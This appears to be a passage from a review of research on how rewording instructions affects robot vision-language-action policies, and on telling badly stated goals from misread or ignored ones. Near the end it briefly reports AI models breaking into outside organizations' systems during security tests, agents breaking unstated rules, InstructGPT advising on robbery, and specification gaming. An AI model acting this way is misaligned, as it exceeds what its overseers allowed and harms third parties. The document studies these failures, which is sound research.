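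### The best wording for unfamiliar tasks

Watts and Cui estimated how much rewording the instructions could improve π0's performance on twelve tasks. For each task, they had a model propose 16 rewordings, tested them, and showed the model the scores before it proposed the next 16. After three rounds, they kept the best wording and measured it again. In five of the tasks, every noun in the standard instruction appeared in the training language, and in the other seven at least one noun didn't. With the standard instructions, π0 did 21 points better on the five tasks with familiar nouns than on the other seven. With the best wordings, the gap shrank to 3 points.

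Choosing the best of many wordings could inflate such a result through luck, but the possible gain from rewording was the same in object layouts that the search had never used. Much of the policy's apparent inability to do new tasks therefore came from trouble with how they were worded. "New" here means only that the tasks involve nouns missing from the training language, and all of them require moving objects around a table. The search also needed hundreds of attempts at each task, so it is a way to measure what the policy can do but is impractical for users.

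### Rules for rewriting instructions

Watts and Cui then looked for wording advice that would carry over to tasks whose wordings nobody had searched. They collected scores for several thousand wordings on other tasks. Some scores came from simulated attempts, and others measured how closely the policy's gripper commands matched recordings of real robots. A large language model condensed the scores into 10 to 20 written rules, such as keeping "plate" and never saying "dish", or replacing "onto" with "on". A language model rewrites each instruction once according to these rules before the robot moves, and the policy itself doesn't change.

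On the twelve held-out tasks, the best set of rules raised π0's success rate by 16% to 27% relative to no rewriting. The range covers three rewriting models and three kinds of instruction, including requests from a survey with 37 responses from people aged 11 to 85. The success rate without rewriting was between 23% and 26%, so the rules added only about 4 to 6.5 percentage points, and the robot still failed about seven times in ten.

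Some of the gain came simply from having a language model clean up the request. Compared with a rewriter with only one generic rule, the learned rules improved success by 23% to 29% on convoluted instructions, but by only 6% to 11% on the survey requests. With π0.5, rules learned in the same way raised success on fine-tuning tasks from 93.6% to 97.8% but did not improve it on the other tasks. The largest gain came from replacing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" with "stove", which raised success by 45 points on the few requests that used those words.

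That written rules help at all suggests the errors are systematic. Li, Tan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by trying to average the errors away. They write the action chosen under the k-th paraphrase as

A_k = a* + b_k + ε_k

where a* is a correct action, b_k is the consistent error that this wording causes, and ε_k is random noise. Combining several paraphrases shrinks the noise, but it removes the consistent errors only if they happen to cancel. They tried this with OpenVLA, an older VLA, which succeeded 85.6% of the time with its training instructions and 47.6% with a paraphrase. Running three paraphrases at every step and choosing the most central of the three actions gave 53.2%, which they couldn't distinguish statistically from using one.

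### Which rewordings do the damage

*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of controlled paraphrases. It builds on LIBERO's Goal suite, where ten tasks share one scene and only the instruction tells the robot which to do. Its 4,092 paraphrases, of 43 types, vary the description of the action and the name of the object separately. Seven vision-language-action (VLA) configurations lost between 22.8 and 51.9 points on the paraphrased instructions.

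Most of the drop in success came from changes to object names. Success was 19.8 to 51.0 points lower when a paraphrase used a synonym for the object, such as "range" for "stove", than when it kept the original name. Training OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, on four times as many tasks did not make it better at handling synonyms. Kim and colleagues point out that robot training data often give each object a single name, whereas a tabletop robot has only a few actions to choose from.

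Indirect requests also lowered average success, from 82.7% with the original description of the action to about 48% with questions and hints, such as "Is the stove heating up?" and "The stove is still off". These are less convincing as paraphrases, because a competent listener might answer the question and leave the stove alone.

*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) reports a similar weakness in small language models that act as agents. Models trained with reinforcement learning handled new descriptions of the action well, but their success collapsed when the instruction used another name for the object, with the median falling below that of language models without this training.

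Changing the sentence structure can also hurt performance. OpenVLA lost 48.0 points on one suite when the structure changed, even though Li, Tan and colleagues had told their paraphrase writer to keep every object reference. It lost less on paraphrases that more closely resembled the training sentence. Human judgments of whether a paraphrase meant the same thing didn't predict the loss at all. This is consistent with a policy that responds more to familiar text than to meaning, although differences between the types of paraphrase explain part of the pattern.

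### How ignoring language can look like robustness

The robot arm that always grasps a scene's usual object has m(s, g) = u(s), so it does the same thing for both sentences in any pair. It would get a perfect score on a paraphrase test even though its action does not depend on the instruction.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models under seven kinds of change, including new camera angles, new lighting and rewritten instructions. Rewriting the instructions lowered scores by 14 to 50 points, but the average loss of 25.3 points was the second smallest of the seven. This was surprising because some rewrites were extreme, such as one that called a plate "the flat surface used for holding food".

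OpenVLA-OFT's success on the Object suite barely changed when it was given a blank instruction. When both the instruction and the required result were changed, for example from fetching alphabet soup to fetching tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the robots usually went for the original object. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) also describes policies that behave the same when given nonsense instructions.

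Li, Tan and colleagues measured how much of a policy's success depends on reading. They kept the scene and the required result but gave the policy another task's instruction, which is a form of instruction swap test (changing only the instruction in a fixed scene, to see whether behavior follows it). With C as the success rate under the correct instruction and W as the rate under the wrong one,

language share = (C − W) / C

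If a paraphrase is no worse than an instruction for a different task, it can't lower the score by more than that instruction does (C − W). OpenVLA-OFT has a language share of 2% on the Object suite, so a paraphrase should lower its score there by about 2 points at most. A good paraphrase score on that suite is therefore almost no evidence that the policy understands paraphrases.

| Policy | LIBERO suite | Language share | Effect of a paraphrase |
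|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 97% | −38.0 points |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 100% | −36.8 points |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 100% | −10.4 points |
| π0.5 | Goal | 100% | −7.2 points |
| π0.5 | Object | 67% | +1.0 points |

The newer policies seem to understand many rewordings. On the Goal suite, where a policy cannot succeed by ignoring the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 lost 10% or less of their success when a paraphrase kept the object names, while OpenVLA lost almost half. Retraining OpenVLA on paraphrases removed nearly all of this drop without making it ignore instructions. Fei and colleagues' conclusion that VLAs largely disregard language is thus true of some policies on some suites, and the same policy can rely heavily on its instructions in one suite and hardly at all in another.

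*ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% success on LIBERO-Plus's rewritten instructions, but this score needs careful interpretation because the benchmark includes suites where the task can be inferred from the scene. On LIBERO-Para, where the scene does not reveal the task, *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found scores from 51% to 82%. It also notes that any single score for "language robustness" would depend heavily on how researchers reworded the instructions.

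### Instructions in other languages

A translation is an extreme paraphrase that replaces every word. In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) translated LIBERO's instructions into nine languages with Google Translate and checked the translations by hand and by translating them back. They tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, again only in simulation. Average success fell from about 97% in English to between 51% and 65%, depending on the policy and language.

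The averages combine very different results across suites. On the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.9% in English to between 6.4% and 15.2% in translation. A robot that picked one of the ten tasks at random and did it perfectly would succeed 10% of the time, so the policy seems to have made almost no use of the translated instructions. On the Object suite, it scored 97.8% in Spanish and 98.4% in English. The Spanish score doesn't show that it can interpret Spanish grocery names, because Li, Tan and colleagues found that it fetched the right object 96% of the time even when the instruction named the wrong one.

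In Arabic, however, the policy's success rate on the Object suite was only 73.2%. Across these two studies, a correct instruction in Arabic did more harm than a wrong instruction in English. If the policy were ignoring the text, neither should have mattered much. Unfamiliar text seems to disturb the robot's movements even when the robot doesn't need the text to know what to do. Some of the loss under rewording may therefore come from this disturbance and have little to do with how the policy interprets the sentence.

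### Rewording and language models

Some language models also do worse when instructions are worded in unfamiliar ways. For *Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, submitted to a 2024 conference, graduate students wrote new instructions for standard tests. Five models of up to 13 billion parameters scored on average 2.2 to 5.6 points lower with these than with instructions from their training. One model scored higher on average with familiar instructions for the wrong task than with unfamiliar instructions for the right one, much as with the English and Arabic instructions above.

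More recent results vary a lot with the model and the test. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested small models on easy multiple-choice questions with 32 versions of the prompt. Accuracy varied by 26 points for a model with half a billion parameters and by 2 points for one with 1.5 billion. For the smaller model, wording accounted for 19% of the variance, and most of the rest came from how many worked examples the prompt included. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reworded all 18 items of a questionnaire and gave both versions to eight models, including Claude Opus 5. The models' scores on the two versions correlated at 0.99, but answering a questionnaire is much easier than carrying out an instruction over many steps.

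Even the best models are less consistent than you would expect from their usual scores. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 families of four closely related questions that most people find easy. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to get all four questions in a family right four times each, the average fell to 85.8%.

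Wording explains only part of this drop. The variants keep the logic of a question but can change its answer, so they aren't strict paraphrases, and the stricter score also counts slips on repeated attempts at the same question. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. If a model had an independent 97% chance of being right on each attempt, it would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster in particular families of questions. A user who asks a question from one of these families may get the wrong answer repeatedly, while most other questions cause no trouble.

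### Misread or badly carried out

In *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*, Kurihara and Sunamoto (2026) tested GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA. The robot is told to pick up one of two identical bowls, either the one on a stove or the one on a wooden cabinet. They replaced "stove" or "wooden cabinet" with synonyms that the training instructions hadn't used. To separate wrong goals from poor execution, they recorded both which bowl the gripper approached and whether the robot finished the task.

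With the original wording for the cabinet, the robot finished all 50 attempts. With synonyms such as "dresser" and "sideboard", it finished 169 of 250, or 67.6%. A benchmark that reported only this number would make it look as though the robot often misunderstood. But it approached the right bowl in 223 attempts and never approached the wrong one. Success is the product of two rates:

P(finish) = P(approach the right bowl) × P(finish, having approached it)

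When the instructions used synonyms, the robot approached the right bowl in 89.2% of trials and succeeded in 75.8% of those, for an overall success rate of 67.6%. Of the 81 failures, 54 came after the robot had approached the right bowl, and in the other 27 it approached neither bowl.

The robot understood the synonyms well enough to choose a bowl, but often not well enough to finish the task. Guessing doesn't explain its choices, because it went to the right bowl in only 4 of 150 attempts when made-up words replaced "wooden cabinet", and it went to the other bowl every time when a synonym replaced "stove". The vision-language model that NVIDIA built the policy from also identified which bowl a synonym meant in at least 149 of 150 cases.

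The wording still caused these failures. Kurihara and Sunamoto replaced the network's internal vectors for a synonym with those for the original word before the vectors reached the part that generates movements. The robot then finished 244 of 250 attempts on the hardest synonyms, up from 158. The goal-to-behavior mapping was therefore at fault, but no wrong goal explains what the robot did, so it didn't misread the goal by the definition used here. A wording failure counts as a misread goal only if the robot competently does something else that the sentence could have led it to do, such as fetching the other bowl.

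By this standard, most of the published wording failures are hard to classify. Kim and colleagues compared the path of each failed attempt with the average successful path and found that 80% to 96% of failures strayed far from it. They take this as evidence that the robot had identified the wrong task, which may be true, but a robot that wanders aimlessly also strays far from the right path. Dong and colleagues examined 100 failures under translated instructions and found that 53 first went wrong while the robot was moving toward its target. A misreading would appear at that stage, but their count doesn't separate robots that went to a wrong object from robots that moved aimlessly.

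The "hot plate" result has the same gap. At least one LIBERO scene has both a stove and a dinner plate, so a robot given the words "hot plate" might go for the plate, which would be a clear misreading. It might also hover over the table until time runs out. Watts and Cui report only how often the robot succeeded, which doesn't distinguish between these failures. Kurihara and Sunamoto's detailed evidence comes from one policy and two tasks, and they warn against assuming that the pattern holds more widely. On a third task, synonyms for "ramekin" led to success only 12.8% of the time, compared with 70.9% for made-up words.

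In the clearest cases from these studies of robots skillfully doing the wrong thing, the robots fetched soup when asked for tomato sauce. The instructions were ordinary, and rewording them would probably not have helped.

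## Robots that do the familiar task instead of the named one

The robots that fetched soup instead of tomato sauce were repeating the task they had practiced in that scene. Of the known failures of instructed agents, this one most resembles the CoinRun agent running to the end of the level. Researchers who examined the networks of such robots found that the name of the requested object was still present in them.

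### Changing one name in a familiar scene

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ran an instruction swap test on four policies. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 are VLAs, while FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, which also learn to predict future video of the scene. The simulated tests used ten scenes from LIBERO-Object. Each scene has six objects and comes with the task of putting one of them in a basket. The researchers left the robot and objects in place and changed only the object named in the instruction, for example from "ketchup" to "milk". Every replacement was visible, within reach and represented in the training data. This gives 60 pairs of scene and object, as in the earlier example of the imaginary robot arm.

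The researchers recorded which object the robot made a committed attempt to reach and whether it then finished the task. They also tested the two VLAs on real robots in six scenes.

| Setting | Policy | Went for new object | Finished with new object | Went for old object | Finished with old object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
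| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

In most trials, the robots' behavior fit m(s, g) = u(s), the rule "grasp this scene's usual object". This matches the definition of goal misgeneralization fairly well. The robots pursued the old object competently and had learned from correct demonstrations. π0.5 could also carry out the new instruction. In simulation, it finished the task in 88% of the trials where it went for the new object. The other policies went for the new object too rarely for a similar comparison.

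### What happens to the instruction inside the network

The instruction did affect these policies. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with a random sentence, success on LIBERO-Object's usual tasks fell from at least 98% to between 49% and 87%. On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the task, success fell to between 4% and 12%.

The researchers also measured how instructions changed the network's planned movements. They applied each network's own output step to its intermediate layers, which shows roughly what movement the network would produce if it stopped there. Naming a different object in the scene changed these predictions more than naming an object that wasn't there, and a random sentence changed them most. These measurements, from one successful run per policy, show that the wording affected the planned movement, but not that it shifted the movement towards the newly named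 object.

Next, the researchers trained linear probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. For each pair of scene and object, they took the network's internal vectors at the words of the instruction and averaged them into a single vector x. The probe computes

xW + b

where W and b are numbers fitted to examples. The result is one score for each possible object, and the probe picks the highest. On examples held back from the fitting, it identified the newly named object almost perfectly, both before and after the policies' fine-tuning on robot tasks. A separate probe could identify the scene from the same vectors almost as accurately.

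Jiang and colleagues then measured how much each kind of input contributed to the part of the network that generates movements. For π0.5, the instruction's share was 25.6% to 27.9% on LIBERO and 9.7% on the real robot. For GR00T N1.7, it was 18.5% to 23.4% on LIBERO and 13.5% on the real robot. Camera images or readings of the robot's own position contributed more. An instruction with a small share could still have a large influence, because specifying one object out of six takes very little information. π0.5's share also varied little across LIBERO's suites, even though they differ greatly in how much success depends on the instruction.

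Fine-tuning changed how the network organized its instruction vectors. In the original π0.5, vectors for the same named object clustered together. After fine-tuning, those in the middle layers clustered by scene instead. To quantify this, the researchers broke the vectors down into 12 components and tested how well the scene and the named target predicted the strength of each one:

U_scene = R²_ST − R²_T

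U_target = R²_ST − R²_S

Here R²_ST is the fraction of a component's variation that scene and target explain together, and R²_S and R²_T are the fractions that each explains alone. U_scene is therefore the additional fraction that the scene explains once the target is known. Fine-tuning raised U_scene and lowered U_target for all 12 components in every analyzed layer from the second onward.

Jiang and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause of the failure. The reorganization accompanied the robots' preference for old objects, but the researchers didn't reverse it to see whether the robots would then follow their instructions.

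### Encoding a goal and being controlled by it

A successful probe shows that a simple calculation can extract some information from a network, but the rest of the network may not extract it. Finding the information is unsurprising here, because the probe read vectors at the words of the instruction, and the object's name was the only word that changed. The result shows that fine-tuning hadn't erased the name, but a network can keep the word "milk" without connecting it to the carton on the table. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, π0.5 received an instruction to pick up the BBQ sauce, but its attention from the object's name stayed on the tomato sauce, which it then grasped.

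We can write the distinction in terms of information. Let G be the named object, Z the instruction's internal representation, S the scene and X the object the robot goes for. If the goal is fully encoded, then

H(G | Z) = 0

because Z leaves no uncertainty about the name. How far the instruction controls the robot's choice is a separate quantity, I(X; G | S). This is the measure that Lian and colleagues used, with the chosen object in place of the action. If people named all six objects equally often, a robot that always obeyed would score 2.6 bits, and one that always took the usual object would score zero. The simulation results work out to roughly 0.3 bits for π0.5 and 0.03 for GR00T N1.7, if we assume that the original instruction always works and every replacement name has the same effect.

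To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to change something inside it and see how the robot's behavior changes. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, did this with five VLAs in more than 420,000 runs, almost all of them simulated. Using probes of internal activity, they could identify the kind of instruction a policy had received, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy. But the policies relied on instructions much less when the scene revealed the task. In four of the five VLAs, the researchers could make the policy choose the right goal without any instruction by editing the network's activity at the positions where the instruction would be. Random edits and edits for other tasks didn't work. So the representation of the goal in those four networks can control behavior, though it often doesn't.

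Grant and colleagues' most dramatic result is harder to interpret. They recorded activity in two late layers of π0.5's movement generator during one task, then overwrote the same layers with it during another task. In simulation, the robot followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of cases. On a real arm, they also moved the object 10 to 15 cm after making the recording, and the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 attempts. They conclude that these layers hold a movement tied to fixed coordinates. But overwriting late layers at every step comes close to replaying the movement, and without the overwriting the same arm went to the object's new position. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how the unaltered policy chooses its target.

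*Seeing Is Not Reaching* has better causal evidence about that choice. In π0.5, the movement generator receives the instruction directly and also through the parts of the network that represent the camera image, which take in the object's name. The researchers swapped the positions of the named object and another object, left the instruction unchanged, and blocked one route at a time. With neither route blocked, the policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64.

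π0.5 was therefore using the image to find the named object, but the direct route usually overrode this by sending the arm to where the object had stood in training. In the original scenes, where both routes lead to the same place, the policy still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked. The older π0 never reached a moved object with either route blocked, and its attention from the object's name didn't follow the object to its new place. It seems to have lost the connection between the name and the object, so two policies can make the same mistake for different reasons.

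These findings complicate the result for π0.5 in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* reports that when a new object was named in an unchanged scene, π0.5 mostly went to where that object had stood in its own training scene. Jiang and colleagues counted trials by object, so they would have counted this as going for the old object whenever the old object was in that spot. It isn't clear how often this happened. If it was common, π0.5 was responding to the new name more than their table suggests, but in a way that still led it to the wrong object.

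In both cases, the fault lay in how the network used the name, so inspecting the goal encoder would not have revealed it. Applying Jiang and colleagues' probe to GR00T N1.7 would have identified the right object almost every time, while the robot went for the wrong one in 96.5% of trials. A probe is more useful for the embedding failures described earlier. If an encoder drops a cube's color, no probe can recover it, so the inspector will know that something is missing.

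### Acting without a usable instruction

Some robots carry on with the familiar task even when the scene or the instruction no longer matches it. *LIBERO-PRO* describes a policy that had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers put alphabet soup in the bottle's place, the robot grasped the soup, although the instruction still named the salad dressing. When they removed the bottle, the robot reached for the spot where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. It also picked up the dressing when its instruction was just "xxx".

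These examples don't show how often such failures happen. Jiang and colleagues' random sentences did lower success, so nonsense instructions do affect some policies. According to *LIBERO-PRO*, memorized movements can go unnoticed because LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions and objects as its training tasks, with only tiny changes in the objects' positions. A policy can therefore score above 90% by repeating movements from training.

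In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a robot stays still when it has nothing to do. A working robot might receive an empty instruction if its speech recognition fails, or a meaningless one if it overhears a conversation. They tested six fine-tuned policies on the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, which share a scene, using 200 starting arrangements of that scene. A policy counted as staying still if the arm moved less than 5 cm, touched nothing and completed no task.

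When given an empty instruction, every policy moved in every episode. Five of the six completed one of the scene's tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. The sixth, SmolVLA, completed one in 2.5%, but it touched the stove first in 198 of 200 episodes. Each policy tended to do one or two particular tasks. π0.5 usually put a bowl on a plate, while NVIDIA's own version of GR00T N1.7 usually put the bowl on top of a cabinet. The policies all started from the same arrangements, so these tendencies must have come from the policies and their training. They resemble a hidden objective that a policy follows when it is given no goal, although changing the random noise in a policy could change which task it did from the same arrangement.

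When told to do another of the scene's tasks, the two GR00T policies in the study completed it in 92% and 96% of episodes. But they moved every time they received an impossible instruction, such as "eat the cream cheese", and completed some unrequested task in 61% and 73% of those episodes. Jang and colleagues attribute the response to impossible instructions to training data in which every instruction comes with a demonstration and no demonstration shows the robot holding still.

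Telling the robots not to act didn't help. Jang and colleagues put "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction, and all six policies still moved every time. Three completed more unrequested tasks than they had without it. Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, and it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts.

Checks outside the policy worked better. One compares the first movements a policy plans under the given instruction with those it plans under an empty one, and holds the arm still if they are nearly the same. This check reliably stopped five of the six policies on empty, vague and nonsense inputs while blocking at most 5% of real instructions, but with π0.5 it blocked 22% of real instructions. Jang and colleagues also fine-tuned GR00T to hold still on such inputs. The fine-tuned model completed no tasks in response to them, though the arm often drifted. It had learned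 to recognize text that doesn't look like an instruction, but not instructions it couldn't carry out. When an instruction named an object that wasn't there, it still moved every time and completed some task in 66% to 70% of episodes.

### How much narrow training data explains

GR00T N1.7 obeyed new instructions on LIBERO-Goal and almost never did on LIBERO-Object. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, found the same contrast in OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 when they swapped in the instruction for another task in the scene:

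| Policy | Did the newly named task, LIBERO-Goal | Did the newly named task, LIBERO-Object | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 0% to 1% | Xie and Alanwar |
| π0.5 | 97% | 28% | Xie and Alanwar |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92% to 96% | 0.5% | Jang and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues |

The obvious explanation is that the LIBERO-Object training data fits "fetch the named object" and "fetch this scene's usual object" equally well. The GR00T figures come from differently trained copies of the model, but that can't fully explain the difference between suites. Xie and Alanwar also tested a single copy of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four LIBERO suites. With unreadable instructions, it succeeded 10% of the time on LIBERO-Goal and 100% on LIBERO-Object.

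Narrow data doesn't fully determine the outcome, however. After a swap on LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT almost always did the scene's usual task. π0.5 did it in only 30% of episodes and did neither task in 42%, although the suite had given it no more reason to read its instructions. (π0.5 obeyed less often in Jiang and colleagues' test, which used different trials and perhaps a different copy of the model.)

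Xie and Alanwar also tried to produce the fault deliberately. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal with a colored square in the corner of every image. Each task had its own color, so the image alone identified the task. When the instruction was changed to name a different task, the policy did the newly named task 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares, so such data was not enough to make this policy ignore its instructions. They suggest that the original model could already use instructions, so learning about the squares would barely have improved its training score. What a network has already learned can therefore determine which of two equally good rules it learns next. This was one fairly short fine-tuning run, and a small square may be easier to overlook than a whole arrangement of groceries.

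Broad training before fine-tuning doesn't reliably protect a policy either. π0.5 still mostly went for the old object after LIBERO fine-tuning, even though it had first been trained on a wide range of data. *Breaking Lock-In* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with small sets of demonstrations. In one real-robot task, the demonstrations only showed bread going onto a plate, and the test was whether the robot would put an apple or a carrot there. A policy fine-tuned on 80 demonstrations, with a method designed to preserve its earlier abilities, succeeded in 3 of 20 trials. π0.5-DROID, a version trained on a large and varied robot dataset, succeeded in 18 of 20.

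π0.5-DROID did much worse when the instruction depended on position or fine detail. Asked for the left of two cups, it succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, and Huang and colleagues say it seemed to switch between the cups at random. Asked to open the door labeled with an apple instead of the one labeled with a banana, it never succeeded. The success counts don't show how many of these failures came from choosing the wrong door and how many from trouble opening it. Still, broad training seems to have taught this policy to respond to the names of common objects without teaching it to follow every kind of instruction.

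Newer systems may do better. *π0.7* (2026), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, says that models often ignore language in scenes where their training data always show the same behavior. The developers built scenes with this bias and report that π0.7 followed instructions that went against it. This is the most direct evidence that a broadly trained robot can avoid the failure, though it comes from the system's own developers.

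Broadly trained robots should therefore do the familiar task less often, especially when an instruction only changes the name of a common object. But if a large dataset covers a thousand kitchens and shows only one task in each, a policy could still learn to recognize the kitchen and do its usual task. Huang and colleagues also point out that developers often fine-tune general policies on a few demonstrations of the job at hand. A robot could then stop following instructions in the place where it works every day, even if it still follows them well in most other places.

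## Telling a badly stated goal from a misread or disregarded one

When a robot fetches soup after someone asks for tomato sauce, the request is clearly not at fault. Fault is harder to assign in longer, more open-ended tasks. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during security tests, and people disagreed about whether the models had followed their instructions. The distinction matters because better wording helps if the instructions were poor, but it may do little if the model understood them and did something else.

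### From intention to action

Let i be the goal a person has in mind and g the goal as they word it for the system. Let c(g) be what a competent reader with the same context would take g to mean, and r what the system takes it to mean. As before, m(s, g) is the goal that the system's behavior fits in state s.

Suppose someone in Paris tells a software agent to book the cheapest flight to London on Friday.

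| Failure | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified goal | c(g) ≠ i | The person wanted a direct flight but didn't mention it, and the agent books one with two stops. |
| Misread goal | c(g) = i, but r ≠ i | The agent takes "London" to mean the city in Ontario. |
| Disregarded goal | r = c(g) = i, but m(s, g) ≠ r | The agent knows which flight is cheapest and books its usual airline anyway. |

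An agent that picks the right flight but can't get the payment page to work has none of these problems. It is just incompetent.

Behavior alone can't show whether an agent misread its goal or disregarded it. The robot arm that always grasps a scene's usual object has m(s, g) = u(s) whether it mistook the name or ignored it. An investigator needs evidence about r to tell which happened, either from the system's reports or from its internals.

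More than one link can fail in the same case, and the errors can cancel out. If the person in Paris meant Ontario, the agent that misread the request would book the right flight. A good result therefore doesn't prove that the agent read its instructions correctly.

### A test for each link

To find out whether the wording was at fault, you can give competent people the same instruction and context and see what they do. If most of them do what the system did, the goal was misspecified. The goals given to the *AM-Bench* agents that broke rules nobody had told them about would probably count as misspecified, since a new employee would break those rules too. But the result depends on who counts as competent, because a professional hacker and an accountant may have very different ideas of what a security test permits.

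To find out whether the system misread the goal, you can ask it to restate the task in enough detail to expose a difference. Greenblatt's question to Opus 4.5 about the async conversion tested this. In robots that encode a goal without acting on it, a linear probe can detect the encoded goal. But asking the system may prompt it to read the task more closely, as it may have done with Opus, and the phrasing of the question can change the answer.

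The remaining test is to spell out the disputed part of the instruction and run the task again. The behavior should improve if the goal was badly stated, or if the system misread it and the new words address the misunderstanding. If the system disregarded the goal, the new wording should make little difference.

| Test | Misspecified | Misread | Disregarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a competent reader have done the same? | Yes | No | No |
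| Does the system restate the intended goal? | No, it restates what the words mean | No | Yes |
| Does explicit wording change its behavior? | Yes | Usually | Little or not at all |

Spelling out a rule also reminds the system of it, which complicates the last test. A system that understood the rule but gave it little weight may obey for a while after someone repeats it. One way to check is to put the clarification earlier in the task. Its effect should last as long as the text remains in the system's context if it corrected a misunderstanding, but may fade if it only drew attention to the rule.

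### An answer that nobody scored

Whether a goal was badly stated can depend on something that never happened. Shah and colleagues found this when they tried to classify the behavior of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Human labelers judged its answers during training, but the finished model would still advise users on the best ways to rob a grocery store.

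This looks like goal misgeneralization, because the model competently did something that seems to go against its training. But OpenAI had told the labelers to put helpfulness ahead of the other two aims during training, so they might have given the robbery advice a high score. In that case it would be what researchers call specification gaming, because the feedback itself was wrong, as it was for the simulated claw that only appeared to grasp the ball.

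Shah and colleagues suggest that the model misgeneralized if the labelers would have preferred a polite refusal to its harmful answer, and was gaming the specification if they would not have. The InstructGPT researchers guessed that scores for the harmful answers would have varied a lot between labelers, with some rating them highly.

Suppose 55 of 100 labelers would have preferred the refusal. By majority vote, the model's answer is a case of goal misgeneralization. If six of those 55 changed their minds, the same answer from the same model would be specification gaming. Shah and colleagues expect such cases to get harder to classify as systems become more complicated, because it will be harder to analyze the feedback and to work out what people would have said about other answers.

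It is also hard to tell whether a goal given at runtime was misspecified, because you need to know what the person would have said about an action they hadn't thought of. Asking them afterwards helps, but by then they know how it turned out. An operator may sincerely say "of course I didn't want that" even though nothing in the instruction ruled it out.

### The stated goal as evidence of the intended one

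A system can allow for bad wording by treating the stated goal as evidence of what its giver wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked this out in *Inverse Reward Design* for agents whose designers write the reward by hand. The designer writes the reward g with certain situations C in mind. By Bayes' rule, the agent's belief about the intended goal i should then be

P(i | g, C) ∝ P(g | i, C) P(i)

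P(i) is what the agent believed before it saw g. For the other term, they assume that designers tend to write rewards that would work well in the situations they considered:

P(g | i, C) ∝ exp(β V_i(g, C))

V_i(g, C) is how well an agent that maximizes g in those situations would do by the standard of i, and β is larger for more careful designers.

Their example is a robot that crosses terrain. The designer thinks only of grass and dirt, but the robot later meets lava. Lava is harmless under one candidate for the intended goal and ruinous under another. Since C contains no lava, V_i(g, C) is the same for both candidates whatever reward the designer writes. The written reward is therefore no evidence for either candidate over the other, and the robot should remain as unsure about lava as it was before. If it plans cautiously, it will go around the lava.

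The same reasoning applies to rules missing from a prompt. A tester who believes a machine has no internet access has no reason to forbid attacks on outsiders, so the lack of such a rule doesn't mean the tester would allow them. The omission would be better evidence of permission if the tester had known about the connection.

This approach also makes it harder to tell misspecified goals from misread ones. A reader who considers what the writer had in mind can recover the intended goal from wording that would mislead a literal reader. So the more we expect of a competent reader, the more failures count as misreadings rather than misspecified goals.

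A reader can also infer too much. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare people who act without trying to teach the robot anything with people who choose their actions to be informative. Let H₀ be the literal person and R₀ the robot that interprets such a person best. Let H₁ be the person who behaves as informatively as possible for R₀, and R₁ the robot that interprets H₁ best. Writing U for how well the pair does at a goal they share,

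U(H₀, R₁) ≤ U(H₀, R₀) ≤ U(H₁, R₀) ≤ U(H₁, R₁)

Each inequality holds because one party's behavior is the best possible response to the other's. A robot that wrongly assumes the person is literal still does at least as well as it would with a literal person, but one that wrongly assumes the person is sending deliberate signals can do worse than it would have without that assumption. The literal assumption is therefore safer when the robot doesn't know which kind of person it is working with.

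This is consistent with the lava example, because a robot can allow for things its designer forgot without treating every detail as a hint. That mistake is tempting in security tests because their designers do plant hints.

### Whether OpenAI's agents followed their instructions

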